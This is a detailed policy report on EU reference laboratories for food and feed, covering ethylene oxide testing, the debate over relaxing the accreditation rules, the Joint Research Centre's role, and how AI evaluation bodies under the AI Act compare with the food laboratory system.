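Suppose some sesame contains 0.08 mg/kg of 2-chloroethanol and no ethylene oxide. The correct total is 0.044 mg/kg, just under the limit of 0.05 mg/kg. A laboratory that forgot the conversion would report 0.08 mg/kg and could reject a legal batch. If the sesame instead contained 0.20 mg/kg of 2-chloroethanol, the total would be 0.11 mg/kg. A laboratory that tested only for ethylene oxide would find none and clear a batch at more than twice the limit.

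According to GBA Group (2021), a commercial testing company, the older German standard method was slow, not very sensitive and could not measure the two substances separately. The company had a financial interest in saying so because it sells tests, but the EURL had also seen a need for a different method.

The EURL at CVUA Stuttgart based its method on QuEChERS, a quick extraction procedure already common in pesticide laboratories. A gas chromatograph then separates the two substances, and a mass spectrometer identifies each by the mass of its fragments. Many laboratories could therefore adapt equipment they already owned. *Toxic gases in food and the threat of ethylene oxide*, in which the instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific describes its own version of the method, gives a time of 25 minutes for one instrument run.

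The EURLs published their report 12 to 16 weeks after the Belgian alert. This was earlier than planned at the October meeting, but at least five weeks after the new import rules took effect. In the meantime, laboratories had to enforce the limit with whatever methods they had.

The E. coli method had taken about a week, but the 2011 emergency was more urgent because people were dying. The risk from sesame came from eating contaminated products over a long time. Some laboratories could already measure ethylene oxide in 2020, so authorities could act while the EURL worked on a better method. The Rome laboratory had also started from an existing E. coli method, on which it had run proficiency tests since 2009, and needed to change only some of the gene tests.

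Ethylene oxide later turned up in other foods, and in 2022 the EU set a limit of 0.1 mg/kg for food additives. Chemists were still refining the analysis in June 2026, when one group published a method that first converts all the ethylene oxide into 2-chloroethanol, so that the analyst has only one substance to measure.

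## The accreditation requirement and the dispute over relaxing it

The Official Controls Regulation in principle requires official laboratories, NRLs and EURLs to be accredited for every method they use in official work, including new ones such as the method for ethylene oxide. Reference laboratories in several fields can't comply. In December 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing the rule, and the proposal was still before Parliament and the Council in late 2026.

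### What an assessor checks

EN ISO/IEC 17025 covers how a laboratory trains its staff, calibrates its equipment, handles samples, calculates uncertainty and corrects mistakes. It also requires the laboratory to show that it is impartial. A single national body in each Member State grants accreditation. These bodies review each other's work, so a certificate from BELAC in Belgium also counts in France.

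The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanies the proposal, describes the accreditation procedure at COFRAC in France. An expert spends about two days on the laboratory's file. A lead assessor and a technical assessor then visit for four days, and assessors return for two days every 15 months. The accreditation comes up for renewal after five years. In a laboratory that tests wheat for toxins, the technical assessor might watch an analyst extract a sample. They might also pick an old report and trace its result back to the raw data, the calibration of the balance and the analyst's training record.

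Validation checks a method, a proficiency test checks a laboratory's results on one material, and accreditation checks whether the laboratory is reliable in its day-to-day work. Accreditation assessors look at validation data and expect the laboratory to take part in proficiency tests regularly. Accredited laboratories can still make mistakes, as the failures in the 2025 rye test show.

### Fixed and flexible scope

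An accreditation's scope is the set of methods it covers. A fixed scope specifies each method exactly, for example a written procedure for one toxin in wheat. To add a second toxin, the laboratory has to apply for an extension and wait for the assessors. A flexible scope describes a group of methods, such as liquid chromatography tests for mould toxins in cereals. The laboratory can add a toxin once it has validated the method itself, and the assessors check its work at a later visit.

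The Regulation explicitly allows a flexible scope of accreditation, which suits laboratories whose tasks change often. The accreditation body has to be confident that the laboratory can validate methods on its own. Validation also requires reference material, so a flexible scope helps little when none exists.

### Exceptions that already exist

Some official laboratories can already work without full accreditation. Under Article 40, a laboratory that only checks meat for Trichinella, a parasitic worm, needs no accreditation if it uses the prescribed methods under supervision and controls the quality of its work.

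Article 42 covers temporary gaps, for example when new EU rules or an emergency require a method for which the laboratory is not yet accredited. The laboratory must already hold accreditation for a similar method. The exception lasts one year, and the authority can renew it once.

Article 41 lets the Commission create a lasting exception under which official laboratories need accreditation for only some of their methods, provided that the laboratory uses those methods regularly and that they are similar to the others and representative of them. A laboratory that tests packaging for dozens of substances with much the same technique could then submit only a few of those tests for assessment.

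Reference laboratories benefit less from these exceptions than official laboratories do. NRLs can use the temporary exception, but the permanent one applies to reference laboratories only in plant health. In other fields, an official laboratory may qualify with accreditation for a few representative methods, while the reference laboratory that guides it must be accredited for all of its own methods.

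### Why reference laboratories fall short

According to the European Commission, the problem is greatest in plant health, feed additives and food contact materials. Plant health laboratories may have to identify any of more than 500 quarantine pests, and may look for the same pest in leaves, roots or soil. There are more than 20 recognised diagnostic methods. Each combination of pest, sample type and method can require its own accreditation file.

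Many of these pests are rare, and for some there is no reference material or recognised method. Without reference material, nobody can organise the proficiency tests that a laboratory needs to keep its accreditation. A laboratory may therefore be able to identify a pest but unable to satisfy the assessors.

The Member States' chief plant health officers have agreed that laboratories will seek accreditation in steps, starting with priorities such as the 20 pests that the EU considers most serious, potato pests, and pests found in outbreaks or imports. Some laboratories have begun to seek accreditation for certain pests, while others have not started. The Commission calls the result "current structural non-compliance".

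The EURLs that consider the present rules too far removed from laboratory practice also include the Commission's own JRC laboratories for feed additives and food contact materials. Member States have repeatedly raised the same problem, and the EURL directors discussed it at a meeting in October 2022.

### What full compliance would cost

The Commission estimated the cost of meeting the present rule, but its figures don't add up. For plant health it used COFRAC's prices. A technical unit is a section of a laboratory that usually specialises in one group of pests, such as bacteria or insects. It pays about €68,000 over five years for accreditation in two methods for one pest. The Commission assumed 142 units, 50 pests for each unit and three types of plant sample:

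68,000 × 142 × 50 × 3 / 5 = about €290 million a year

After the reform, each unit would need accreditation for one pest instead of 50, at a total cost of about €5.8 million a year. The saving should therefore be about €284 million, but the Commission gives €478 million.

The error is in the annex on methodology. The Commission calculates a five-year cost of €484 million for a single type of sample. It then treats this as an annual cost and subtracts the €5.8 million, which is the annual cost for three types of sample.

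For feed additives and food contact materials, the Commission assumed 56 laboratories with 600 methods each. At BELAC's prices, the fees are €3,550 per method per year, or €119 million in total. Staff time costs another €6,800 per method per year, or €228 million in total. The Commission gives only €19 million for staff and doesn't show the calculation in the annex. That is a twelfth of €228 million, so the Commission may have used a monthly figure by mistake.

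| Annual amount (€ million) | Commission's figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Plant health: saving | 478 | 284 |
| Feed additives and food contact materials: fees | 119 | 119 |
| Feed additives and food contact materials: staff | 19 | 228 |
| Feed additives and food contact materials: saving | 124 | 313 |
| Total saving | 602 | 597 |

The corrected savings for feed additives and food contact materials are still based on the Commission's assumption that 10% of the cost would remain after the reform. The two errors happen to almost cancel out.

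The case for the whole legislative package depends mainly on savings from accreditation. The Commission expects the package to save public administrations €661 million a year, and accreditation accounts for 91% of that.

However, this is what governments would pay if every reference laboratory complied fully, not what they spend now. The Commission itself considers full compliance unattainable. At three months of work per method, the middle of the Commission's range, 600 methods would occupy 30 full-time staff in each laboratory for five years. The reform would mostly spare laboratories a future expense and would probably affect current budgets far less.

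The plant health figure is probably too high, even as an estimate of full compliance. The Commission counts the full €68,000, including a first audit and annual fees, for every pest and every type of sample. But a laboratory can add methods to an existing accreditation for about €5,700 each at COFRAC's prices. If each unit paid for one accreditation and 299 additions, the annual cost for all 142 units would be about €50 million instead of €290 million. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because assessors would need longer visits to check so many methods.

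The Commission also gives little attention to flexible scope. It notes that COFRAC charges about €64,000 on average for a flexible scope, close to the price of a fixed one, and then multiplies the cost by the number of pests, even though the main advantage of a flexible scope is that a laboratory can add related methods without a new application each time. Wider use of flexible scopes might achieve part of the saving without a change in the law, at least for pests with existing reference material.

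### What the draft law would change

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or COM(2025) 1030, would amend ten regulations on food and feed. It is part of the Commission's tenth "omnibus" package, which aims to reduce the burden of EU rules. Most of the proposal concerns other subjects, especially pesticides, and its changes to the Official Controls Regulation also include faster border clearance for plants.

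The following table is based on the draft in the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (8 June 2026).

| Article | Who is affected | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | Official laboratories | The Commission could also allow accreditation under a standard other than EN ISO/IEC 17025 |
| 93 | EURLs | The Commission could designate laboratories that use another standard or lack accreditation for some methods |
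| 100 | NRLs | Competent authorities could do the same in cases that the Commission defines |
| 144 | Parliament and Council | They could object to the Commission's new rules for EURLs or revoke its power to make them |

The draft does not specify an alternative to EN ISO/IEC 17025. One candidate might be ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, which could suit an institute that tests both patient samples and food.

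Laboratories would benefit only after the Commission had set the conditions in delegated acts. It would have 18 months to do this for plant health NRLs, and their present exception would remain in the meantime, for up to two years. If the Commission missed its deadline by more than six months, these laboratories could lose the old exception before they had a new one. The draft sets no deadline for feed additives, food contact materials or EURLs, so the JRC's laboratories could wait longer.

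### Progress in the Council and Parliament

A working group of the Council discussed the proposal at 11 meetings before the presidency presented the June draft. The main disagreements were about pesticides. By then, Parliament and the Council had adopted a separate, urgent part of the package on data protection for biocides.

The Member States agreed their negotiating position on 30 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026). The report covers pesticides, biocides and feed additives but not laboratories, so it does not show whether the articles on accreditation have changed since June.

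In Parliament, the environment and agriculture committees share responsibility. They held a joint debate in May and appointed two Italian members, Michele Picaro and Herbert Dorfmann, to lead the work. Parliament had apparently not adopted a position by 26 November, when FoodNavigator's *Omnibus X* (2026) reported that negotiations could begin once it did. The Council presidency wants an agreement by the end of 2026, which leaves very little time.

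### The case for relaxing the rule

The Commission, the JRC's laboratories and many Member States support more flexibility. They argue mainly that experts who prepare for audits have less time to diagnose pests or develop methods, and that a small NRL may have only a few people who can do either. The Member States' laboratories that responded to the Commission's consultation also wanted to keep the general system of quality assurance.

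If no plant health laboratory can fully comply with the accreditation rule, an authority can't easily use non-compliance to identify the weak ones. Traders may also use a laboratory's formal breach to dispute a sound result.

Accreditation offers limited protection for the rarest methods anyway. An assessor can check that a laboratory has a sensible procedure for a pest it has never received, but without reference material, neither the assessor nor the laboratory can find out whether the procedure works there.

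### The case against

This part of the package seems to have drawn little organised opposition. Nearly 6,000 of the 6,440 responses to the Commission's call for evidence came from citizens, mostly through campaigns, and pesticides were the main subject of public debate.

Critics of the package have made broader objections. *Food and feed omnibus* (Giufrè, 2026), an article for the advocacy group The Good Lobby, reports that 573 scientists have asked Parliament to pause the whole proposal. In *Key Points for Consumers*, the European consumer organisation BEUC accepts targeted improvements but warns that simplification must not make inspections less intensive or less transparent. The accreditation change would not reduce the number of inspections, but it could make some of the results they rely on less certain.

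Relaxing accreditation for rarely used methods also calls for caution because staff get little practice with them and organisers seldom offer proficiency tests for them. Without accreditation, outsiders may never examine how a laboratory uses these methods.

Representative methods solve only part of this problem. A laboratory accredited for a PCR test for one plant bacterium has shown assessors that its staff can extract DNA, avoid contamination and interpret the signal, and these skills carry over to tests for other bacteria. But a test for a second bacterium might also react to a harmless relative, and only validation of that test, not accreditation for the first, can show whether it does. The exception is therefore safer for methods that an EURL has validated across several laboratories than for those a laboratory has developed itself.

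The wording of the June draft is a bigger concern. Article 41 would still require official laboratories to be accredited for representative methods that they use regularly, except for some pests that have no validated detection method. Articles 93 and 100 contain no such minimum for reference laboratories, even though these laboratories guide the official ones.

The European Commission writes in its working document that accreditation will remain for priority pests, feed additives, food contact materials and routine methods, where it is feasible and proportionate. The June draft does not include this commitment in Article 93 or Article 100. It also does not limit either article to the three problem areas, so the Commission could later extend the exceptions to laboratories for pesticides or Salmonella. Parliament and the Council could block such an extension but not amend it.

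The simplest remedy would be to copy the two conditions from Article 41 into Articles 93 and 100, with an exception for pests without a validated method. This would still remove most of the burden, because the Commission already assumed in estimating the saving that reference laboratories would keep accreditation for a few representative methods.

The Commission also has an interest in the outcome. Two of the EURLs that asked for relief belong to the JRC, and under the new Article 93 the Commission would set the conditions for such exceptions. Their complaint may well be justified, since NRLs outside the Commission have the same difficulty. But the Commission's interest is a good reason to keep some assessment by an independent national accreditation body.

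## The Joint Research Centre as a reference laboratory

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is part of the European Commission, so in the three fields where it hosts an EURL, the Commission supervises a laboratory it also runs. For genetically modified (GM) food and feed additives, the Commission also makes the final decision on whether a product may be sold, based partly on its own laboratory's report.

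### What the JRC is and what it hosts

The Euratom treaty of 1957 created the JRC as a nuclear research centre, and it officially took up other subjects in the 1970s. According to the JRC's *Annual report 2017* (2018), it is the only Commission service that does its own research, and it had 2,787 staff at the time. A later JRC guide mentions about 2,000 scientists. They work on subjects as different as satellite mapping and artificial intelligence, and the food laboratories are a small part of the JRC.

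| JRC laboratory | Legal basis | Checks methods before a product is authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| GM food and feed | Article 93(5) and Regulation (EC) No 1829/2003 | Yes |
| Feed additives | Article 93(5) and Regulation (EC) No 1831/2003 | Yes |
| Food contact materials | Probably Article 147, which preserves older designations | No |

Article 93(5) of the Official Controls Regulation exempts the laboratories for GM food and feed additives from the usual procedure for choosing a host. The JRC therefore did not have to compete for these roles, and it holds them without a fixed term or the regular review of its designation that Sciensano faces. But both laboratories must still be accredited and impartial, and the Commission must review the mandate and operation of every EURL from time to time.

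Article 93(5) does not mention food contact materials. FoodNavigator's *EU sets up food contact materials reference lab* (2006) reports that this laboratory opened in Ispra, Italy, in December 2006, when the 2004 Regulation was in force. Simoneau also describes its work in 2014 as implementing that Regulation. Under Article 147, designations from the 2004 Regulation remain valid until the Commission designates a laboratory for the same field under the new rules. This is most likely why the JRC still holds the role.

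The Commission could therefore give the reference laboratory role for food contact materials to another institute through an ordinary public selection. To move the roles for GM food or feed additives, the EU would have to change the laws that name the JRC.

### How a feed additive gets its method

In official controls, the JRC's laboratories support NRLs much as other EURLs do. Before a GM food or a feed additive is authorised, the JRC must also establish that official laboratories will be able to test for it.

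Decoquinate, for example, is a feed additive that protects animals against intestinal parasites. EU rules allow 20 to 40 mg per kilogram of feed, but no more than 0.5 mg per kilogram of muscle meat. To enforce these limits, inspectors need one method to measure decoquinate in feed and a much more sensitive one to measure it in meat.

The JRC's own staff describe the procedure for additives in von Holst, Robouch and colleagues (2015), *The work of the European Union Reference Laboratory for Food Additives (EURL)*:

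1. The company sends the JRC three samples of the additive and pays a fee.
2. It applies to the Commission and sends a dossier to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). For each method, the dossier normally contains a written procedure, a validation by one laboratory, and a report from a second, independent laboratory that has confirmed the results.
3. The JRC appoints a rapporteur, which can be an NRL or the JRC itself, to examine the data and draft an evaluation report. The other NRLs comment on the draft. The final report normally goes to EFSA, the Commission and the company within three months.
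4. EFSA gives its opinion on whether the additive is safe and works. It also looks at the JRC's report, as it did for the amino acid L-lysine sulphate, according to the Norwegian legal database Europalov.
5. The Commission drafts a regulation to grant or refuse authorisation, and the Member States vote on it. An authorisation lasts ten years.

The JRC publishes its reports, and the methods are not confidential, so any control laboratory can use them. Competitors benefit too, because most authorisations allow any company to sell the additive.

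Methods for analysing feed additives get a lighter check than detection methods for GM plants, which normally go through a trial in twelve laboratories. A second laboratory's results show that a method can work outside the company, but perhaps only when experts use it. Von Holst and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to judge from a dossier whether an ordinary control laboratory could follow the written procedure without major problems.

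Some additives can't be measured in feed. Cassia gum, a natural binder, is such a complex mixture that no method can determine how much of it a feed contains. The EU can instead set quality criteria for the gum itself, which inspectors can check before it is mixed into feed, using methods the company supplies.

Many additives could be sold before this check was complete. Most of the several hundred applications that the JRC had received by 2015 were for additives already authorised under older rules, which could stay on the market during the evaluation. Only about 30 applications a year were for new additives or new uses.

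### Fees and the changes of 2026

The full fee is €6,000. According to the European Commission's *Rates for fees as referred to in Article 4(1)* (2009), €2,000 of this supports administration and sample handling, and the other €4,000 supports the rapporteur's evaluation.

The laboratory charges the companies whose methods it judges, which might make it seem compromised, but they pay before the evaluation begins and pay the same whether the report is favourable or not. The sums are also small. Thirty new applications a year at the full rate would bring in €180,000, well under half the average EU grant to an EURL in 2019.

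The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/94* (2026) revised the procedure from 5 February 2026. A company that renews an authorisation no longer has to send new samples if those in storage still match the product it intends to sell, unless the JRC asks for replacements or extra ones. The fees for renewals, and for changes to an existing authorisation, now depend on the work involved:

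| New samples needed | New evaluation needed | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | €0 |
| No | Yes | €4,000 |
| Yes | Yes | €6,000 |

The JRC can also ask for an additional fee if more work turns out to be necessary after the company has applied. For example, a renewal that first appeared to need no evaluation might need one because analytical methods have improved. The company has 15 days to object. If it does, the JRC must state in its report which tasks it could not carry out. A company is unlikely to object over a few thousand euros if EFSA and the Commission would then have to rely on an incomplete report.

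The same regulation gives the JRC more freedom in dealing with the NRLs that help it evaluate additives. The Commission used to list these laboratories in a regulation and needed a committee procedure to change the list, which was too slow when a country wanted to replace its laboratory. The JRC now publishes the list on its website. It no longer has to issue guidance on how it chooses rapporteurs or collect yearly estimates of how many applications each NRL can handle.

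The list in the Joint Research Centre's *EURL-FA* has 33 entries, from 25 Member States and Norway. Malta and Romania have none, which the rules allow because taking part is voluntary. The Austrian agency AGES appears twice because Bulgaria has also designated it.

### The European Network of GMO Laboratories

For GM food, the JRC also works with the European Network of GMO Laboratories (ENGL). The Joint Research Centre's *European Union Reference Laboratory for Genetically Modified Food and Feed* describes the network as supporting the EURL. ENGL's members are laboratories that enforce GMO rules. Some, but not all, are NRLs.

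An NRL has a legal status with attached duties, whereas the ENGL is a forum for experts, in which laboratories agree on technical questions such as how precise a DNA test has to be. The ENGL's conclusions are not binding by themselves and take effect when others adopt them. For example, the EURL judges companies' methods against the ENGL's criteria, and Parliament and the Council cited the network's findings in the 2026 law on new genomic techniques.

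This arrangement lets the laboratories that will have to use a method help set the criteria for judging it. It also means that enforcement laboratories across Europe share responsibility with the Commission for criteria that companies may dispute.

Some in industry would prefer a more central system. The biotechnology association EuropaBio (2021) argued that DNA analysis under the laws on GM food and feed additives is a task for the EU reference laboratories and should not be transferred to other laboratories. One laboratory would certainly give more uniform results. But EuropaBio seems to have misread the Regulation, which leaves the analysis of official samples to official laboratories. The JRC could also hardly test every suspect shipment of maize or soya in the EU.

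### The laboratories the JRC gave up in 2018

The JRC hosted six EURLs in 2016, according to FoodNavigator's *EU Reference Laboratories support for 2016/17 revealed* (2016). Four of them worked only on official controls, and at the start of 2018 the JRC stopped hosting three of these, the ones for heavy metals, mycotoxins, and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs).

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/192* (2018) states that the JRC had informed the Commission's health department that it would not continue, but gives no reason. The decision fits the strategy the JRC adopted in 2016, which put more weight on collecting and interpreting science for policymakers. Running annual proficiency tests for national laboratories is less obviously part of that task. But the strategy can't be the whole explanation, because the JRC kept its role in food contact materials, where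 it does the same kind of work and no statute required it to stay.

The Commission opened a call for successors in January 2017 and used the change to widen all three fields:

| JRC laboratory until 2018 | Successor | Wider field |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy metals | DTU Food, Denmark | All metals, and nitrogenous compounds |
| PAHs | DTU Food, Denmark | All contaminants that form during processing |
| Mycotoxins | RIKILT, Netherlands (now Wageningen Food Safety Research) | Mycotoxins and plant toxins |

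The German laboratory CVUA Freiburg did not take over any of the JRC's three EURLs, although FoodNavigator also counted it among the successors. The same regulation extended Freiburg's existing EURL, for dioxins and PCBs, to other persistent pollutants.

The handover left two months without an EURL. The Commission adopted the regulation on 8 February 2018, more than five weeks after the JRC's end date, and the new hosts planned to start in March. The gap probably did little harm in fields where proficiency tests take place about once a year. The JRC had also run a last test for heavy metals in fish feed in 2017 and planned to report the results that November (Joint Research Centre, 2017).

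RIKILT's *EURL mycotoxins & plant toxins work programme* (2018) shows what a new host needs from its predecessor. RIKILT planned to publish the JRC's methods and validation reports on its own website, update the list of NRLs, and use raw data from 11 years of JRC proficiency tests to advise the Commission on how well methods should perform. It also planned to collect the remaining reference materials from the JRC's site in Geel, Belgium.

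Those materials reached Wageningen only in December 2018, nine months after RIKILT had started, according to the RIKILT programme for the following two years. RIKILT expected to add toxins to the cereal for its first proficiency test because it couldn't get suitable naturally contaminated material at short notice. The test still took place in summer 2018, and 39 of the 49 participants were NRLs (Kolmonen, 2018, *EURL-NRL Workshop Mycotoxins and plant toxins*).

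Work on plant toxins took longer, because the EURL had not covered them before and Member States first had to appoint NRLs. RIKILT had planned to send out samples in June 2018 for a test of pyrrolizidine alkaloids, toxins found in some weeds, but it trained the NRLs first and postponed the samples to February 2019. National governments also needed time to adjust. Italy did not align its laboratory for metals in food with the new EURL until June 2019, according to the ISS, the Italian health institute.

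### A laboratory inside the Commission or in a national institute

Stability is the most obvious argument for keeping a reference laboratory inside the Commission. A national institute depends on its government for many of its resources, such as buildings and experienced staff, so a budget cut at home could weaken it even if the EU pays all the eligible costs. Its country can also leave the EU. The University of Reading's *Council Minutes, 7 December 2017* (2017) mention two British EURLs, including one for brain diseases such as BSE, that were to lose their designation because of Brexit.

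But the JRC gave up three laboratories even though its host, the Commission, was in no danger of disappearing. For GM food and feed additives, the JRC's legal obligation probably protects the work better than its place in the Commission does. Parliament and the Council could give a national institute the same protection by naming it in a law, though they could not stop its government from cutting the rest of its budget.

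The JRC has a clearer advantage in neutrality. It sells no food, has no national industry to protect, and describes its work as "independent of Member States, industry or other interests". Unlike the laboratories in Rome and Wageningen, it also never has to follow up poor proficiency test results from an NRL of its own. Neutrality matters most in authorisation, where a company might suspect a national institute of favouring a domestic competitor.

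The Joint Research Centre's closeness to lawmaking is less of an advantage than it seems, because national institutes that host reference laboratories also advise the Commission. RIKILT's first programme, for example, included work on revising the EU's performance criteria for mycotoxin methods.

National institutes often have more practical experience with official samples than the JRC, which has no national control programme to give it regular practice. Their research groups can also combine related fields. One group at DTU Food runs three EURLs, for pesticides in cereals, processing contaminants and metals, according to DTU Food's *Analytical Food Chemistry*. Von Holst and colleagues write that methods for feed additives are so varied that a sound assessment requires the combined knowledge of all the NRLs, which means even the in-house laboratory depends on national expertise.

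Competition should favour national institutes as well, because the Commission can compare several applicants before it chooses. The benefit depends on how many apply, which the 2018 regulation does not show because it lists only the winners.

The division that emerged in 2018 is mostly sensible. Companies need a neutral place to send their samples, and someone has to keep those samples for as long as the product is authorised, so a permanent public body suits this work. Proficiency tests and training can move to another host with modest delays, as the handover showed. It is unknown whether the NRLs do better under the new hosts than they did under the JRC, and a comparison would be difficult because the fields widened at the same time.

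### Whether the Commission can supervise its own laboratory

Article 99 subjects the JRC's laboratories to the same checks as other EU reference laboratories. But if a check revealed a problem, one Commission department would have to find fault with another, and both answer to the same Commissioners.

The strongest sanction, withdrawal of the designation, is also hard to apply to the JRC. For GM food and feed additives, the law itself gives the JRC its role, so there is no Commission designation to withdraw and only milder measures remain.

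Outsiders provide better checks. A national accreditation body assesses the JRC's laboratories, NRLs comment on its draft reports on feed additives, and EFSA reads the final versions, which anyone can download. These checks work well for a single method, because other chemists can find errors in a published report. They are weaker for questions about the laboratory as a whole, such as whether it trains NRLs well or spends its money sensibly.

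The NRLs are not fully independent reviewers either. The JRC appoints the rapporteurs and can share its fees with them, and since February 2026 it has not had to set out criteria for choosing them. At €4,000 per evaluation, the money is unlikely to stop an NRL from raising concerns, but an NRL that wants more of this work has some reason to stay on good terms with the JRC.

Sound science can also arouse suspicion. The Commission proposed the 2026 law that frees many gene-edited plants from GMO rules, and one argument for it was the ENGL's finding that laboratories can't always identify such plants. Even a laboratory independent of the Commission couldn't distinguish two plants with identical DNA. But the finding came from a network that supports the Commission's own laboratory, and it helped the Commission's case, so critics had an easy reason to doubt it.

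An outside review of the JRC's laboratories every five years, with a published report, would resolve much of this doubt. The reviewers could come from NRLs and from reference laboratories outside the EU, and could report to Parliament and the Member States as well as the Commission. The case for a review would be stronger if the European Commission's December 2025 proposal became law, because the Commission could then relax the accreditation requirement, as the JRC's laboratories for feed additives and food contact materials have asked.

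## AI evaluation bodies and the places they could take in such a hierarchy

As of late 2026, no organisation that tests AI systems has the legal role of an EURL. Several governments run institutes that evaluate AI models, and EU law gives testing tasks to other bodies. None has a mandate to supply methods to a network of national laboratories and score their results.

These bodies also test two very different things, general-purpose AI models and products that contain AI. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of tasks, and only a few companies build the most capable ones. Evaluators examine these models in depth, often for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The many products that contain AI range from software that ranks job applicants to devices that read medical scans. Evaluators usually check whether these products meet legal requirements,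 which is closer to the work of an official food laboratory.

| Body | Role in AI | Nearest counterpart in food |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office of the European Commission | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models and some systems built on them | Competent authority, but for the whole EU |
| National market surveillance authorities | Check AI products on the market | Competent authorities |
| Notified bodies | Assess some high-risk products before sale | None |
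| Scientific panel | Advises on models and test methods | EURL, for advice only |
| Testing support structures (Article 84) | Will test products for authorities and develop methods | Official laboratory and EURL combined |
| Joint Research Centre | Commissions and carries out research | None so far |
| UK and US government institutes | Develop tests and run them on advanced models | All three tiers, in part |

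### Supervisors and testers under the AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for models and products. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*.

The strictest product rules, which cover "high-risk" systems that could harm people's health, safety or rights, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. For now, national authorities therefore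 have few requirements to test products against, apart from the Act's outright bans.

The AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It also hires contractors. According to the European Commission, a recent call for tenders included a contract for evaluating AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks in many steps.

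The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many products whose developer also built the underlying model. Suppose a Danish company sells recruitment software based on an American developer's model. The Danish market surveillance authority supervises that software, but if the American developer sells its own recruitment software based on the same model, the AI Office supervises it. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into a system under its sole supervision, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

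Two nearly identical products could therefore come before different authorities. If the authorities test them differently, one product might pass and the other fail, like the wheat that is legal in one country and illegal in the next. Food law deals with this problem through the duty to designate official laboratories and NRLs, but the AI Act has no equivalent. Authorities can at least discuss the problem in a standing group of market surveillance authorities, for which the AI Office asked Member States to nominate members in July 2025.

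Notified bodies have no real counterpart in food control. They are organisations, often private companies, that developers pay to assess products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, they mainly assess AI in products that already need an outside check, along with some biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Developers of some other systems, such as recruitment software, assess their own products.

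The Omnibus lets notified bodies already working under certain product laws assess AI too, provided that someone has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Each designation will use a list of codes to show which kinds of AI the body may assess. The codes are broad, with one covering all generative AI systems and another covering agents together with any other emerging technology. A food laboratory with a fixed accreditation scope has to list each written procedure, so an outsider can learn far more from its certificate about what it can do.

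If a product under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. This will probably be rare, because the AI Office's powers over developers' own systems exclude regulated products such as medical devices, and among the other high-risk uses only biometric systems can need an outside assessment.

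### The scientific panel

The scientific panel gives the AI Office independent advice. Its tasks include helping to develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's (2025) call for members. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which testers score a model. The panel can also help market surveillance authorities at their request, including in cross-border cases.

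The European Commission sought 60 experts, all independent of AI providers, to serve renewable 24-month terms on a panel. They can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, as Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe. The panel seems to have started work only recently. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Framework Takes Shape*, a post on a small technology website, dates the panel's appointment to 1 June 2026.

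The panel could do the advisory part of an EURL's work, but it has no laboratory. Its sixty individual members, on two-year terms, would find it hard to maintain test equipment or run the same comparison test every year. Member States may have to pay for the panel's help at the same rates the Commission pays, whereas in food the EU covers all of an EURL's eligible costs.

### The testing support structures of Article 84

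Article 84 of the AI Act comes closest to creating an EURL for AI. It requires the Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" (European Commission, *Article 84*). These structures are meant to support enforcement and reinforce the capacities of the Member States, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures*.

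Article 84 takes most of the structures' tasks from Article 21(6) of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the general law on checking products (consolidated text, European Union, 2024). It also requires the structures to advise the Commission, the market surveillance authorities and the AI Board, in which the Member States are represented.

| Task | EURL | Article 84 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Test what inspectors bring in | Rarely, mostly in outbreaks | Yes, when an authority or the Commission asks |
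| Develop methods | Yes | Yes |
| Advise | Mainly the Commission and NRLs | The Commission, the AI Board and national authorities |
| Provide reference materials | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Organise comparison tests | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Train national laboratories | Yes | Not mentioned |

The structures would mostly do what official laboratories do for food, on behalf of authorities that have no laboratory. This makes sense as a start, because a comparison test needs several laboratories. But if some countries later build their own laboratories, nobody will have the explicit task of checking that their results agree. National authorities will probably also be free to use other facilities, since designation under the 2019 law does not limit their choice.

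Under the 2019 law, the Commission assists a network of product authorities with work that includes proficiency tests and inter-laboratory tests. The Commission could use this role to organise comparisons for AI, whereas EURLs have a duty to organise them for food and feed.

It is also unclear which of the 2019 law's other conditions apply. The law requires testing facilities to be accredited and to work only for public authorities, but Article 84 refers only to the law's list of tasks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1267* sets out a procedure for designating facilities under the 2019 law, but Article 84 does not state whether this procedure covers AI.

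Article 84 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*. The Commission does not seem to have designated a structure as of early December. The article sets no deadline, and the Omnibus did not amend it.

### A pilot for authorities and larger facilities for developers

The Commission's most concrete proposal for pooled AI testing is a pilot project for Union testing facilities, for which it invited applications between February and May 2024. Ideal-ist's *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* lists three deliverables for the project: a validated set of test procedures and tools, training material for market surveillance authorities, and recommendations for a permanent facility. The project would also contribute to European standards and test some AI systems to try out its approach.

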